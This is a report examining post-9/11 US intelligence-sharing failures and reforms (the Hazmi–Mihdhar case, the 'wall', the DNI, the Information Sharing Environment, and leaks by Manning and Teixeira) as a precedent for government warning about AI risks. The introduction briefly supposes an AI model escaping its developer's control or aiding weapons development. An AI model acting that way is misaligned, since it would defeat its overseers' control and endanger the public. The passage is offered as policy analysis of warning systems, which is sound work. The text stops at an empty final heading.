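# US fusion centers and post-9/11 information-sharing reforms as a precedent for AI warning

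## Why the 9/11 Commission asked agencies to share

On September 11, 2001, nineteen al Qaeda hijackers seized four airliners and killed nearly 3,000 people. Investigators soon learned that American intelligence officers had known about two of the hijackers since January 2000 and had not told the people who could have looked for them. In response, Congress and the White House reorganized the intelligence system, creating a Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the agencies and a National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) to pool their information on terrorism. States and cities, with federal support, set up fusion centers, where officers from several agencies compare reports on threats. Later laws encouraged companies to exchange warnings about cyber attacks with the government.

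Artificial intelligence now raises a similar problem. The first sign that an AI model can help someone build a weapon, or has escaped its developer's control, will probably appear inside one of the few companies that train the most capable models, and someone in government may need to hear about it quickly. Whether reforms made for terrorism can guide that kind of warning depends first on whether the diagnosis behind them was correct. The ten members of the 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks and reported in 2004, gave a more complicated account than the popular one that agencies failed to share information.

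In this report, a warning is a judgment that a harm is coming, delivered in time to someone who can act on it. Fusion means pooling information and staff from two or more agencies to spot what each would miss alone. Classification is a government's system for restricting information whose release could damage national security. Even officials with clearances customarily receive such information only if their work requires it, a rule known as "need to know." An AI institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department or Britain's AI Security Institute.

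The American government also divides intelligence work by place, with the CIA collecting abroad and the FBI investigating at home. *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's final report, explains why officials protected this division. In the 1970s congressional investigators disclosed that the FBI had spied on a wide range of political figures, including Martin Luther King Jr., and had authorized unlawful wiretaps. The share of Americans with a "highly favorable" view of the Bureau fell from 84 percent to 37 percent, and in 1976 the attorney general issued guidelines to restrain domestic collection. Combining foreign and domestic information would therefore loosen a safeguard that people had good reason to build.

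### What the CIA knew about Hazmi and Mihdhar

The Commission's main example is the case of Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, two of the five men who crashed American Airlines Flight 77 into the Pentagon. The Commission's staff statement *Three 9/11 Hijackers*, written for a public hearing, reconstructs the early part of the case almost day by day.

The lead came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In late 1999 NSA analyzed communications associated with three men named Khalid, Nawaf and Salem, from sources with direct links to al Qaeda's 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa. Officials concluded that the men might be part of "an operational cadre". NSA had enough information in its own database to identify Nawaf's surname, but its staff saw their job as answering requests from agencies such as the CIA, and no one had requested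 it.

In early January 2000, American officials followed a man they knew as Khalid from Yemen, through the United Arab Emirates, to a suspicious meeting in Kuala Lumpur. They identified him as Khalid al-Mihdhar and obtained a photocopy of his Saudi passport, which contained a US visa. By January 5, the CIA knew that he had al Qaeda connections and could travel to the United States.

It is less clear what the FBI knew at that point. A CIA headquarters cable of January 5 told officers in the field that the FBI had received Mihdhar's travel documents, but the Commission's staff concluded that the weight of the evidence was against this. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, heard about the operation in his regular briefings and was told that the CIA would contact the FBI if an FBI angle developed. Four FBI agents assigned to the CIA's bin Laden unit were among those who opened the incoming cables.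 According to a CBS News report on a later official inquiry, one of them described the visa in a draft for the FBI that same day. The draft needed clearance from the unit's deputy chief, which the agent never got. Everyone involved later said they remembered nothing about the document. The two agencies had already tried the standard remedy of seating their people together, but news of the visa still did not reach the FBI.

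The surveillance failed when Mihdhar flew to Bangkok with two companions on January 8. American officials there learned of the flight too late for anyone to track the men on arrival. CIA headquarters searched its files for the names it had and found nothing. A request to NSA would have produced the name Nawaf al-Hazmi, and the State Department's records would have shown that he too held an American visa, issued by the same consular post as Mihdhar's on almost the same day. The head of the CIA's al Qaeda unit told his superiors on January 12 and 14 that the tracking was continuing, but the Commission's staff found no evidence of any tracking after the men disappeared in Bangkok. Hazmi and Mihdhar landed in Los Angeles on January 15.

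In March 2000 a cable from Bangkok reported Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. Several people in the bin Laden unit opened it and did nothing, and investigators found no evidence that anyone sent the news to the FBI. Hazmi and Mihdhar were by then living in San Diego.

The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red* describes four more chances in 2001. In January, a source whom the CIA and the FBI handled jointly recognized a man in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur, with 90 percent certainty, as the man known as Khallad, who had helped direct the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole three months before. That connected Mihdhar to a proven al Qaeda planner. The FBI agents on the Cole case did not learn of the identification until after September 11, because the source spoke essentially no English, the FBI agent on the scene did not understand the source's languages, and the CIA officer, a friend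 of the agent, usually did not stop to translate. The CIA recorded the identification in internal reports that FBI investigators could not read.

In May a CIA official on loan to the FBI reread the old cables, including those on Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. He was focused on Southeast Asia and did not raise with his FBI counterpart the possibility that the men were in America. On June 11 a CIA analyst and an FBI analyst took the surveillance photographs to the Cole agents in New York. The agents asked why anyone had been following the people in them. The FBI analyst had NSA reports that partly answered the question, but she did not share them because they carried a notice against disclosure to criminal investigators without Justice Department permission. The CIA analyst knew about the visa and the flight, but nobody asked him what he knew and he did not volunteer it.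 He said afterwards that he had no authority to answer FBI questions about CIA information. On June 13 Mihdhar received a new American visa, and on July 4 he flew to New York.

The last chance came when an FBI analyst at the bin Laden unit went through the Kuala Lumpur material in her free time, at a colleague's request. By August 21 she had found the cables on the visa and the flight, and she saw at once what they meant. The immigration service told her the next day that Mihdhar had re-entered the country. On August 24 the State Department's list of suspected terrorists, TIPOFF, finally included both names. *Two September 11 Hijackers*, a chapter of a Justice Department review, records the FBI's position that it learned only in late August 2001 that the pair were al Qaeda operatives who had come to the United States.

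Even then the search was slow. The request to find Mihdhar went to New York on August 28 labeled "Routine", which allowed thirty days for a response. The office gave it to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He got as far as sending a query to Los Angeles on September 11. The watchlisting also did not keep the men off a domestic flight, because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had its own no-fly list of 12 names, which was not linked to the roughly 60,000 names in TIPOFF.

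### The wall

The criminal investigators on the Cole case were among the people best able to find Mihdhar, and in August some of them wanted to join the search. The FBI analyst who had drafted the lead told one of them that he could not take part because of "the wall" between intelligence and criminal work, and that he should destroy his copy of the lead. He replied that "someday someone will die" because of such decisions.

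The wall began with a reasonable legal worry. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which requires a court to review surveillance of foreign powers and their agents inside the United States. A FISA warrant does not require evidence of a crime, so courts held that foreign intelligence had to be the "primary purpose" of a search; otherwise prosecutors could use the law to get around the rules for criminal warrants. According to the Commission, the 1994 prosecution of Aldrich Ames for espionage alarmed lawyers in the Justice Department's intelligence office because agents and prosecutors had consulted so often that a judge might have ruled that they had misused the FISA warrants, and Ames might have escaped conviction. In July 1995 Attorney General Janet Reno issued formal procedures that regulated how intelligence reached prosecutors and also required officials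 to pass it on.

Officials misapplied the procedures almost at once. The intelligence office made itself the sole gatekeeper, a role Reno's procedures did not give it, and threatened to stop presenting the FBI's warrant requests to the court if it could not control the flow of information. The FBI's deputy director told agents that too much sharing could be a career stopper. Agents came to believe, wrongly, that they could give no FISA material to colleagues on criminal cases, and then that they could give them no intelligence of any kind. Reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 each concluded that people were routinely ignoring the intent of the procedures.

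The mistake kept the Cole agent from searching for Mihdhar, even though the agent could have done so under the existing criminal case and NSA had approved the release of its information to criminal agents. Rewriting the 1995 text would therefore have fixed only part of the problem, since the text already allowed most of what people needed. They had settled on the most cautious reading of it, and they faced no penalty for doing so.

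### The Phoenix memo and the Moussaoui arrest

Two other leads from that summer mostly stayed inside the FBI. On July 10, 2001, Kenneth Williams, a special agent in Phoenix, wrote a memo that the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005) examines. Williams had noticed how many people of interest to investigators were attending flight schools in Arizona, and he suggested that bin Laden might be coordinating this. He recommended that headquarters list the country's aviation schools, establish contact with them, discuss the theory with other agencies and seek authority to get visa information on applicants. The managers he addressed the memo to did not see it before the attacks. The Commission did not think that prompt action on it would have exposed the plot, since Williams was thinking of bombs on aircraft, but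 it might have made headquarters take the next case more seriously.

That case began in Minneapolis on August 15, when the FBI opened an investigation of Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen with little knowledge of flying who wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. He had $32,000 in the bank and could not plausibly explain where it came from. Immigration officers arrested him for overstaying his visa. The local agents suspected a hijacking and wanted to search his laptop, but headquarters did not believe the agents could show a link to a "foreign power", as FISA required. A headquarters agent complained that Minneapolis was trying to get people "spun up". The Minneapolis supervisor agreed, and said he was trying to stop someone from flying a plane into the World Trade Center.

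Agencies did share information in this case, but incompletely. On August 23 the CIA's director, George Tenet, received a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly". He regarded it as an FBI matter and did not raise it with the White House or the FBI. The FBI's acting director did not learn of Moussaoui's arrest until September 11. On September 4 FBI headquarters sent a summary to six agencies, including the FAA. It gave the facts but left out the case agent's view that Moussaoui planned to hijack an aircraft, which was the part that amounted to a warning. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General blamed these failures partly on individuals and partly on the FBI's lack of an effective analytical program.

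All this happened during the heaviest run of terrorist threat reporting that officials could remember. They closed the embassy in Yemen and moved the Fifth Fleet out of port in Bahrain, but did very little at home. At a White House meeting on July 5, the CIA briefed domestic agencies on the threat, and attendees recalled being told not to disseminate what they heard. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary to send to field offices but never received one. A National Security Council official instead remembered that attendees were told to take the information back to their agencies and do what they could with it. Wider circulation might not have changed much, however. A White House counterterrorism official told the Commission that domestic agencies lacked the "playbook" for such threats that agencies overseas had.

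### Incentives, networks and someone in charge

The recommendations are in *How to Do It?*, chapter 13 of the 9/11 Commission's report. The commissioners begin by warning against the phrases "information sharing" and "connecting the dots", which in their view describe "the symptoms, not the disease". The disease was that no one was in charge of a case like Mihdhar's and able to draw intelligence from anywhere in the government, assign tasks and check that they were done. Later they call resistance to sharing the biggest impediment to analysis that uses every source. The two statements are slightly in tension. The reforms that followed drew on both, but the second came into general use.

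The 9/11 Commission argued that agencies' incentives discouraged sharing. Officers risked criminal, civil or administrative sanctions for disclosing too much, but faced no penalty for withholding information or classifying a document too highly. Withholding a fact was therefore sensible for the individual even when it was bad for the country. The need-to-know rule made matters worse because it assumes that someone can tell in advance who will need a fact. In January 2000, NSA's undistributed information on Hazmi was available to anyone who asked for it, but an officer who had never seen a clue would not have known to ask. The commissioners wanted agencies to adopt a culture of "need to share" instead, in which they would owe it to taxpayers to make what they had collected available for use.

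The commissioners also proposed that the author of a report separate the information from its sources and methods while drafting, starting with the version that could reach the most readers and was "still meaningful". Readers who needed more could query the network, whose rules would determine access, and every query would leave an audit trail. At the June 2001 meeting in New York, such a report might have let the FBI analyst tell the Cole agents that Mihdhar had a link to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. The agents knew that facility from the embassy bombings and would have wanted to know more about him. The commissioners half acknowledge a limit of the proposal with the words "still meaningful", since the content of an intercepted call often reveals how it was obtained.

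Agencies at the time sent information to their own databases and retrieved it from there. The Commission preferred a decentralized network in which each agency keeps its database and the others can search it, with access controls on particular data instead of a barrier around the whole network. It took the design from a Markle Foundation task force, a private group of security, technology and legal specialists. Dempsey (2004), in *Moving from 'Need to Know' to 'Need to Share'*, made the task force's case shortly after the Commission's report came out, and paired the network with privacy and due process guidelines, internal oversight and oversight by Congress. The commissioners agreed that the technology was easier than setting rules on who could acquire and use the data, which the government lacked. They thought only the president could force the agencies to agree on those rules.

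The two new institutions were meant to address the complaint that nobody was in charge. A National Counterterrorism Center would combine analysis with joint operational planning, and a National Intelligence Director would control budgets and set common standards across the agencies. The commissioners illustrated the center's work with a suspected terrorist traveling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur, an example plainly based on Mihdhar's case. The center's staff would identify him, assign the overseas work to the CIA, the border to Homeland Security and anything inside the country to the FBI, and then follow the case to its end. The commissioners admitted that this arrangement might concentrate too much power in one place, and that a director without an agency of his own might have a weak base of support.

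### Four failures, of which sharing was part of one

The 9/11 Commission's proposals for information sharing rest on a narrower set of facts than its report as a whole. In *Foresight—and Hindsight*, the Commission blames failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management. It counts failed handoffs between agencies as management failures.

The Commission meant something fairly technical by "imagination." Since Pearl Harbor, warning specialists had developed a routine for anticipating surprise attacks: they thought through how an enemy might strike, chose indicators that would reveal an attempt, collected intelligence on those indicators, and prepared defenses against the worst possibilities. The Commission wrote that these methods "did not fail; instead, they were not really tried." The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not apply them to aircraft used as weapons. An analyst who had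 done so would soon have seen that the terrorists' hardest problem was finding a suicide operative able to fly a large jet, and would have listed flight training as an indicator. The Phoenix memo and the news of Moussaoui's arrest would then have reached people who were already looking for suspicious flight students.

The policy failure was that neither the Clinton nor the Bush administration decided how serious the threat was. The intelligence agencies had not completed a national estimate of the terrorist threat since 1997. A week before the attacks, Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, still asked in writing, "Is al Qida a big deal?" Capabilities were weakest at home. The FBI could not connect what its field agents knew to national priorities, and air defense planners who imagined a hijacked airliner assumed it would come from overseas.

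The best illustration of the management problem is a memo Tenet sent to senior officials in December 1998. He wrote that "We are at war" with al Qaeda and that he wanted no people or resources spared, but the memo changed almost nothing. The head of NSA thought it applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it applied to everyone else, since they were already doing all they could.

### Was the diagnosis right?

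By a rough count, better sharing could have helped with half of the ten "operational opportunities" the Commission listed. Five involve facts that someone held and did not pass on, including the visa, the Los Angeles flight and the identification of Khallad. In the other five, nobody planned how to follow the men across borders, or people had the information and did not understand what it meant. In *Spying Blind* (2007), the political scientist Amy Zegart compiled a longer list of missed opportunities at the CIA and the FBI. She attributed them mainly to the agencies' structure, culture and incentives, which had not adapted after the Cold War, and much less to individual lapses. Her account fits the Hazmi and Mihdhar record well, because the same kinds of omission recurred over twenty months among different people, most of whom were trying hard.

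The best evidence that sharing helps comes from the last weeks of 1999, when the government did it. Jordan had arrested 16 al Qaeda members, and a customs agent caught Ahmed Ressam bringing explosives across the Canadian border to attack Los Angeles airport. Information then flowed widely, even to local police and airport managers who had never seen such material. The Commission credits shared information for this mobilization at least as much as the general anxiety about computer failures at the new year. The two effects can't really be separated, and news coverage also played a part, since Ressam's arrest led the television news for a week. In the summer of 2001 officials raised an alarm at least as urgent, but almost entirely in secret, and the domestic agencies never mobilized. Even during the millennium alert, however, when attention to al Qaeda was at its height, officials lost track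 of Hazmi and Mihdhar.

Roberta Wohlstetter, whose study of Pearl Harbor the Commission quotes, observed that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear", but that beforehand it is obscure and has several possible meanings. The Phoenix memo is easy to pick out now, but in 2001 it was one document among threat reports that Clarke numbered in the tens of thousands and probably the hundreds of thousands. More sharing at first makes relevant signals harder to find, because every reader also gets more irrelevant ones. By 2004, officials who had resolved to avoid the mistakes of 9/11 were passing almost every reported threat, however dubious, as far up as the president.

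The Commission's staff answered Wohlstetter's point about hindsight in the case of the Mihdhar lead. They wrote in their statement on the hijackers that al Qaeda was by all accounts the government's first national security priority in January 2000, and that analysts already rated the sources behind the lead among the very best they had. Criticism of how officials handled it therefore depends little on hindsight. This argument seems right for January 2000, but it is weaker for the Phoenix memo, whose author was worried about a different kind of attack.

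Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, made the broadest objection, in a dissenting review of the report in 2004 and in later books. He argued that surprise attacks often succeed however well a government is organized, because the attacker chooses the time, place and method and the defender cannot guard everything. In his view, the commissioners described a hard problem and then prescribed a reorganization that did not follow from it. He also thought centralizing could do harm, because rival agencies with different habits catch different things, while a single hierarchy may settle on one view and miss the rest.

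The Commission agreed with more of Posner's first point than its reputation suggests. It did not think that watchlisting Mihdhar and Hazmi would by itself have prevented the attacks, since al Qaeda had replaced operatives who failed to get into the country and neither man was a pilot. It said that finding them in late August would have taken "luck as well as skill". But it rejected the claim of many FBI witnesses that agents who found Mihdhar could only have followed him onto the plane. They could have held both men on immigration violations or as material witnesses in the Cole case, and the detention alone might have derailed the plot. The Commission had little evidence for or against Posner's second point, because no intelligence director of the kind it proposed had ever existed. It argued for one by analogy, chiefly with the joint commands that Congress imposed on the armed services in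 1986.

The Commission's evidence on who knew what, and when, is about as good as such evidence gets. It establishes that officers withheld useful facts without meaning harm, and that they believed in prohibitions that did not exist. It can't show how often the same habits protected a source or kept a false alarm from spreading, because the commissioners studied one disaster and worked backwards from it. In 2004 the Commission was predicting how a center or a director would perform, and only the later record can test that prediction.

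Applying this precedent to AI is further complicated because nearly every fact in these cases was already in a government file. Companies were involved mainly through aviation security, where airlines ran the passenger checks under FAA rules and pushed to keep costs down. A longtime FAA security official told the Commission that the carriers' approach to security regulation was to "decry, deny and delay". Chapter 13 extends its sharing proposals to "relevant private-sector databases" in half a sentence. The rest of the proposals, including the incentives and the audit trail, deal with officials who already have the evidence and work for the same president.

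## The Director of National Intelligence and the limits of wider sharing

President George W. Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act on December 17, 2004, less than five months after the 9/11 Commission reported. Congress accepted the Commission's proposal for a Director of National Intelligence (DNI) but gave the new director less control over the agencies than the commissioners had wanted.

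Until then one official, the Director of Central Intelligence, had advised the president, run the CIA, and led the intelligence community (the CIA, the NSA, parts of the FBI and the other agencies that collect and analyze intelligence). Critics had long thought this too much for one person. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Director of National Intelligence Statutory Authorities* (2011), they complained that directors focused mainly on the CIA, and that the large technical agencies inside the Defense Department served the armed forces first. The Secretary of Defense controlled an estimated 85 percent of the intelligence budget, and many observers thought he had the most influence.

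Congress split the job between a CIA director and the DNI, who advises the president and leads the intelligence community. The DNI may not also head the CIA or any other agency. This rule keeps the DNI from favoring an agency of his own, but it also leaves him with the weak base of support that the commissioners had worried about.

### Powers and limits

The act as passed (U.S. Congress, *United States Statutes at Large, Volume 118, 108th Congress, 2nd Session*, 2004) strengthened the director's authority in several areas. Congress has since amended the act, so the figures below come from the 2004 text.

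| Power | Old director | DNI under the 2004 act |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Helped to develop it | Determines the national intelligence budget that goes to the president, and directs how the White House budget office releases the money |
| Moving money | Only if the affected agencies did not object | With the budget office's approval and after consulting the agencies; less than $150 million and less than 5 percent of a department's or agency's intelligence funds in a year, unless its head agrees |
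| Moving staff | Up to one year, and only if the affected agencies did not object | Up to two years, under procedures worked out with the agencies; also up to 100 people to a new intelligence center in its first year |
| Senior posts | A limited say | Must agree to the choice of NSA director and several other agency heads; only gives advice on the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency |
| Setting tasks | Collection | Collection, analysis and distribution, except where the Secretary of Defense sets tasks under agreed plans |

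The DNI's largest gain was power over the budget. He could withhold funds from an agency that ignored his priorities, and if a department's comptroller defied him, he had to tell the president and Congress within 15 days. But he had only a part in preparing the separate budgets for military intelligence, which remained the Secretary of Defense's responsibility.

The caps on moving money are tight for large agencies because the lower of the two limits applies. An agency with $10 billion can lose at most about 1.5 percent in a year without its department's consent, and an agency with $1 billion at most 5 percent. The money must also go to a more important activity. If George Tenet had held these powers in 1998, he could have backed his memo on al Qaeda with some money and staff. To shift a large sum, he would still have needed the agreement of the departments he was trying to influence.

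Section 1018 of the act protected those departments more generally. It required the president to issue guidelines so that the DNI would use his powers in a way that "respects and does not abrogate" the legal responsibilities of department heads. Almost anything a DNI does to the NSA affects some responsibility of the Secretary of Defense, so a department could use this language to resist many of the DNI's actions. By December 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service, no president had issued the guidelines. Some inferred that no DNI had pushed the departments hard enough to make them ask for guidelines. Others thought that guidelines, if issued, might further weaken the DNI's office.

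Michael McConnell, the second DNI, reportedly complained in April 2007 that he had no direct line of command over any agency except the CIA, because each of the others sat inside a cabinet department. He conceded that the act had strengthened his office significantly, and that intelligence leaders had never fully explained the new powers to the agencies in written guidance. Bush revised the main executive order on intelligence in 2008 partly to fix this. The House intelligence committee was disappointed that the DNI had not done more to direct the agencies with the powers he already had. McConnell and the committee were probably both right. A director who needs the departments' cooperation for anything large has good reason to avoid fights over small things, so his powers go untested.

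Congress responded to Richard Posner's worry that centralization would stifle rival views. It required the DNI to ensure that agencies regularly produced competing analyses and that policymakers heard about real disagreements. It also required the DNI to make someone responsible for "red-team" analysis, in which analysts argue against the prevailing conclusion.

### The quarrel over station chiefs

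In 2009 a dispute over who could choose the senior US intelligence representative at an embassy tested the DNI's authority over the CIA. Large American embassies have officers from several intelligence agencies, and the senior representative deals with the host country's services. For decades the CIA station chief had held that role. The 2004 act did not make clear whether the DNI could choose someone else, which Time magazine attributed to hasty drafting. McConnell's office had tried to claim that right in 2008, but the CIA had stopped it.

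The third DNI, retired admiral Dennis Blair, tried again on May 19, 2009, with a directive asserting that he could, "in rare circumstances," name an officer from another agency. CIA director Leon Panetta was legally Blair's subordinate, but he believed the White House was still considering the question. The next day he sent a cable telling station chiefs, in effect, to ignore the directive until the National Security Council had settled the matter, according to HeraldNet's *Dueling spy chiefs* (2009).

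Each side had a reasonable case. In some countries the United States has few human spies and depends on intercepted communications, so a senior NSA officer might be the better representative. But CIA officials argued that two chains of command in one embassy would slow operations that needed quick decisions, and that ambassadors and foreign services would not know whose word to rely on. CBS News' *CIA Ahead in Intelligence Turf War* reports that they also said the arrangement could disrupt the coordination the DNI existed to improve.

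The dispute took about six months to settle. Neither the National Security Council nor James Jones, the national security adviser, could resolve it, and the Senate intelligence committee sided with Blair. Vice President Joe Biden then met with the two men at least twice and in the autumn sided with Panetta. Under a memo signed by Jones, the posts would always go to the CIA, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House brokers intelligence dispute* (2009). The White House also rejected Blair's request for a place in the chain of command for covert action, the secret operations that presidents order and the CIA carries out. Blair told his staff that he had at least gained the job of assessing how effective sensitive operations were. An anonymous intelligence official replied in the Los Angeles Times' *CIA spy missions will be reviewed* that the direct line between the White House and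 the CIA "isn't changing."

Blair had to write the outcome into a revised directive, dated December 23, 2009, and later publicized by the Federation of American Scientists. It made the CIA station chief the DNI's representative "in all cases." A DNI who thought a station chief was doing the job badly could complain to the CIA's director and, if the problem lasted six months, recommend the officer's removal. Blair announced his resignation on May 20, 2010, a year and a day after his first directive. By then he also faced criticism over the attempted bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day.

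The dispute over appointments mattered because the DNI issued an order, the CIA's director countermanded it within a day, and the CIA's director won. The act had made the DNI senior, but when the two disagreed, the result depended on whom the White House supported. Amy Zegart called it a fight over "who's in charge of the playground." The appointments themselves were of little importance, and the CIA may well have been right about how to run an embassy.

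DNIs did better with work that threatened no agency's mission. Ten years after their report, the ten former 9/11 commissioners interviewed senior officials and found that the agencies had accepted the DNI as manager of the intelligence community (Gorton, Kerrey and colleagues, 2014, *Today's Rising Terrorist Threat and the Danger to the United States*). More than 10,000 civilian employees had done a tour of duty outside their own agency, and the agencies were moving to a common computing system. Many officials told them that personal chemistry between intelligence leaders and the Pentagon mattered at least as much as legal authority. The former commissioners still wanted Congress to give the DNI full power to shift funds, and to stop appropriating much of the intelligence budget through the Defense Department.

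### A program manager without command

The act also addressed the complaint that agencies withheld information. Section 1016 required the president to create an Information Sharing Environment, a set of common rules, standards and networks through which federal agencies, states, cities and companies would exchange information on terrorism. Its design closely followed the decentralized network that the Commission had taken from the Markle task force. It also included a directory for finding documents and colleagues, and checks on users' identity.

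Some provisions addressed habits that had kept information about Hazmi and Mihdhar from being shared. The president had to issue guidelines for separating facts from sources and methods, as the Commission had proposed. Agency heads had to reduce overclassification and unnecessary requirements for the originator's approval, and to offer incentives for sharing. Congress also anticipated that agencies might rely on the new National Counterterrorism Center to pass information along, so an agency required to give information to another department would normally not meet that duty just by sending it to the center or to the DNI.

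The president had 120 days to name a program manager, who would run the project for two years. Congress gave the manager "governmentwide authority," but the duties were to plan, assist, monitor, assess and report. Agency heads had to comply with the rules, but the manager could not punish those who didn't or change an agency's budget. Congress authorized $20 million a year for the whole project in 2005 and 2006.

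The first serious criticism came in March 2005 from the WMD Commission, a presidential commission that had studied why American intelligence was wrong about Iraq's weapons. Its chapter *Information sharing* (2005) described the program manager's role as "at bottom, only advisory." Disputes that the manager could not resolve would go to the White House budget office. The commission also thought the restriction to terrorism was unworkable, because agencies were unlikely to build one system for intelligence about terrorists and another for intelligence about biological weapons. The program manager might therefore have too little power to achieve sharing but enough to delay the DNI's broader work on it.

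The WMD Commission recommended putting the program manager under the DNI, though it saw two objections. Congress had deliberately placed the manager outside the intelligence community to reach police forces, regulators and companies that normally had no dealings with it. The community also contained some of the worst offenders in failing to share information. The Commission answered that agencies could simply wait out a temporary manager, whereas the DNI was permanent and had budget powers. It admitted that it was more confident about the problem than about this solution. Bush adopted the solution in June 2005. The manager then relied for authority on the DNI, who in turn depended on the departments.

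The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, keeps a list of government activities at high risk of failure or mismanagement. In January 2005 it added the sharing of terrorism-related information, because the government still lacked a reliable way to analyze this information and get it to the people who needed it on time and in usable form. GAO removed the subject from the list in February 2017, after judging that the agencies had met all five of its criteria: committed leaders, enough capacity, a plan of action, monitoring and demonstrated progress.

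This was an achievement for officials who could not give orders, but four of the five tests concern program management. Completed milestones are much easier to document than a warning that reached someone who acted on it. Failures also continued while the program was improving. In March 2011 the FBI's representative in Moscow received a lead from Russian intelligence about Tamerlan Tsarnaev and did not notify the CIA. Two years later Tsarnaev and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon. The former 9/11 commissioners cited the case as evidence that sharing was not yet routine, although one veteran official had told them it was far better than ever. They also judged that sharing among federal agencies had greatly improved, but that judgment rests mostly on the word of people who had run the system.

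### Who decides who may read it

More fundamentally, the WMD Commission objected to the word "sharing," which implies that the agency that collects information owns it and may choose whether to let others have it. The commission believed that this information belongs to the government and that officials hold it in trust. It wanted agencies to submit all their intelligence to the common environment, with suitable restrictions, and to put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to keep something out.

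The commissioners wrote that limiting access would often be right, because careless exposure can kill an agent or ruin a technical system that cost billions of dollars. But they objected to letting the collecting agency decide, because its incentives favored withholding. They had found that rules on withholding were unclear, that agencies applied them inconsistently, and that nobody held collectors accountable for withholding wrongly. The people responsible for sharing and for security often reported through separate chains of command that met only near the top. Small disputes were not worth taking that high, so nobody settled them. The commissioners wanted one official under the DNI to be responsible for both sharing and security.

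One objection to wider sharing is that the agency that collected a report knows best what could expose its source. An analyst elsewhere may not realize that only three people attended the meeting a report describes. Sharing a report with another agency can also give that agency's partners access to it. The NSA, for example, let intelligence officers from trusted foreign countries use its networks, but the CIA did not want any foreign national to see information about its human sources.

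One of the WMD Commission's proposals partly addresses this reply. Highly sensitive reports would stay restricted to named readers, but other people with clearances could learn from a catalog that the material existed and whom to ask for it. With such a catalog, a searcher in January 2000 would have learned that NSA held something on Nawaf al-Hazmi without seeing the intercepts. The commissioners acknowledged that even a catalog entry would sometimes reveal too much.

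They were right about incentives, and the hijackers' case supports their view. It is less certain that an official under the DNI would decide better. The press and Congress notice a leak immediately, but a report that failed to reach an analyst may never come to light. Anyone who answers for both will feel more pressure to prevent leaks, even with no sources of their own to protect.

### The cables

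In 2010 the government suffered the kind of leak security officials had feared. After September 11 the State Department had put many of its embassies' cables in a database that other agencies could search. Readers could reach it through SIPRNet, the Defense Department's network for information classified up to Secret, which had several hundred thousand users. State let those agencies decide which of their people could use the database.

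Chelsea Manning, a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst at a base near Baghdad, was one of those users. She worked on Iraq, but the database let her read cables from embassies all over the world. In the spring of 2010 she copied more than 250,000 of them, took them out on a disc and sent them to WikiLeaks, an organization that publishes secret documents. Newspapers in several countries began reporting on them that November. The senior officials who spoke to Gorton and colleagues said that Manning's leaks, together with a later one by Edward Snowden, seriously damaged national security and foreign policy.

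Within days of publication, the State Department cut SIPRNet's connection to the database. In March 2011 Patrick Kennedy, the department's under secretary for management, told a Senate committee that other agencies still received cables by direct distribution and through a smaller top secret network. But a military analyst who had only SIPRNet could no longer search the collection. State's reaction was understandable because the leak hurt its embassies, and it could stop supplying documents but could not itself fix the missing safeguards on the Army's computers.

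President Barack Obama responded by signing Executive Order 13587 in October 2011. It made agency heads responsible for both sharing classified information and safeguarding it on their networks, and required each to appoint a senior official to oversee both. Every agency with classified networks had to set up a program to detect insiders who misused their access. The order also created an interagency steering committee and a task force on insider threats. Six years earlier, the WMD Commission had similarly recommended giving both responsibilities to one official, but it wanted a single official under the DNI rather than one in each agency.

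### Was sharing to blame?

The former 9/11 commissioners argued that the Manning and Snowden leaks should not interfere with the exchange of information about terrorism. They noted that both leakers were junior and could reach vast amounts of classified material that they did not need for their work. They thought the remedy was better data security and access controls. The commissioners had an interest in this conclusion because they had recommended wider sharing.

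The evidence mostly supports them. The WMD Commission had described the necessary safeguards in 2005: strong identity checks, encryption, software that spots unusual behavior, audits that include asking people why they opened a report, and terminals with "no ability to write to a CD". It said all of these technologies were available off the shelf. Manning used a disc drive on a classified computer, and no alarm sounded as she downloaded a quarter of a million documents. It is hard to think of a legitimate reason for an analyst in Iraq to copy that many. Even just monitoring the volume of downloads might have caught her, without stopping any analyst from reading a cable.

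Snowden's case also counts against blaming leaks on sharing between agencies. He was an NSA contractor, and the surveillance documents he leaked in 2013 were largely the NSA's own. An agency that exchanged nothing with the rest of the government could have suffered much the same loss.

Wider access still carries a risk that controls cannot entirely remove, because more people could leak and each could leak more material. Some controls also bring back the problem they were supposed to solve. If a rule confines an analyst in Baghdad to cables about Iraq, someone has decided in advance what the analyst needs, which is the need-to-know principle in a new form. The former commissioners accepted in 2014 that need-to-know controls might suit other subjects, but they considered counterterrorism an unusually strong case for sharing because its clues look harmless until someone puts them together.

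Auditing seems the better first choice for information whose value is unpredictable, because it lets people read material no one foresaw they would need and then checks for behavior that does not look like reading. Restricting access in advance would shut those readers out, but it makes more sense when a single document could do grave harm, because an audit would come after the document had already been taken.

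Audits also depend on people acting on the findings. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman who maintained computer systems for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts, posted classified documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, on the chat service Discord. His technical job gave him broad access but did not require him to read intelligence reports. The Air Force's inspector general found that colleagues and supervisors had noticed him looking at material he had no reason to see, and that some deliberately did not report all they knew to security officials. Obama had ordered agencies to watch for insider threats more than a decade earlier. Like the CIA officers who opened the cable about Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles, Teixeira's superiors knew the important fact but did too little about it.

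### The office since 2025

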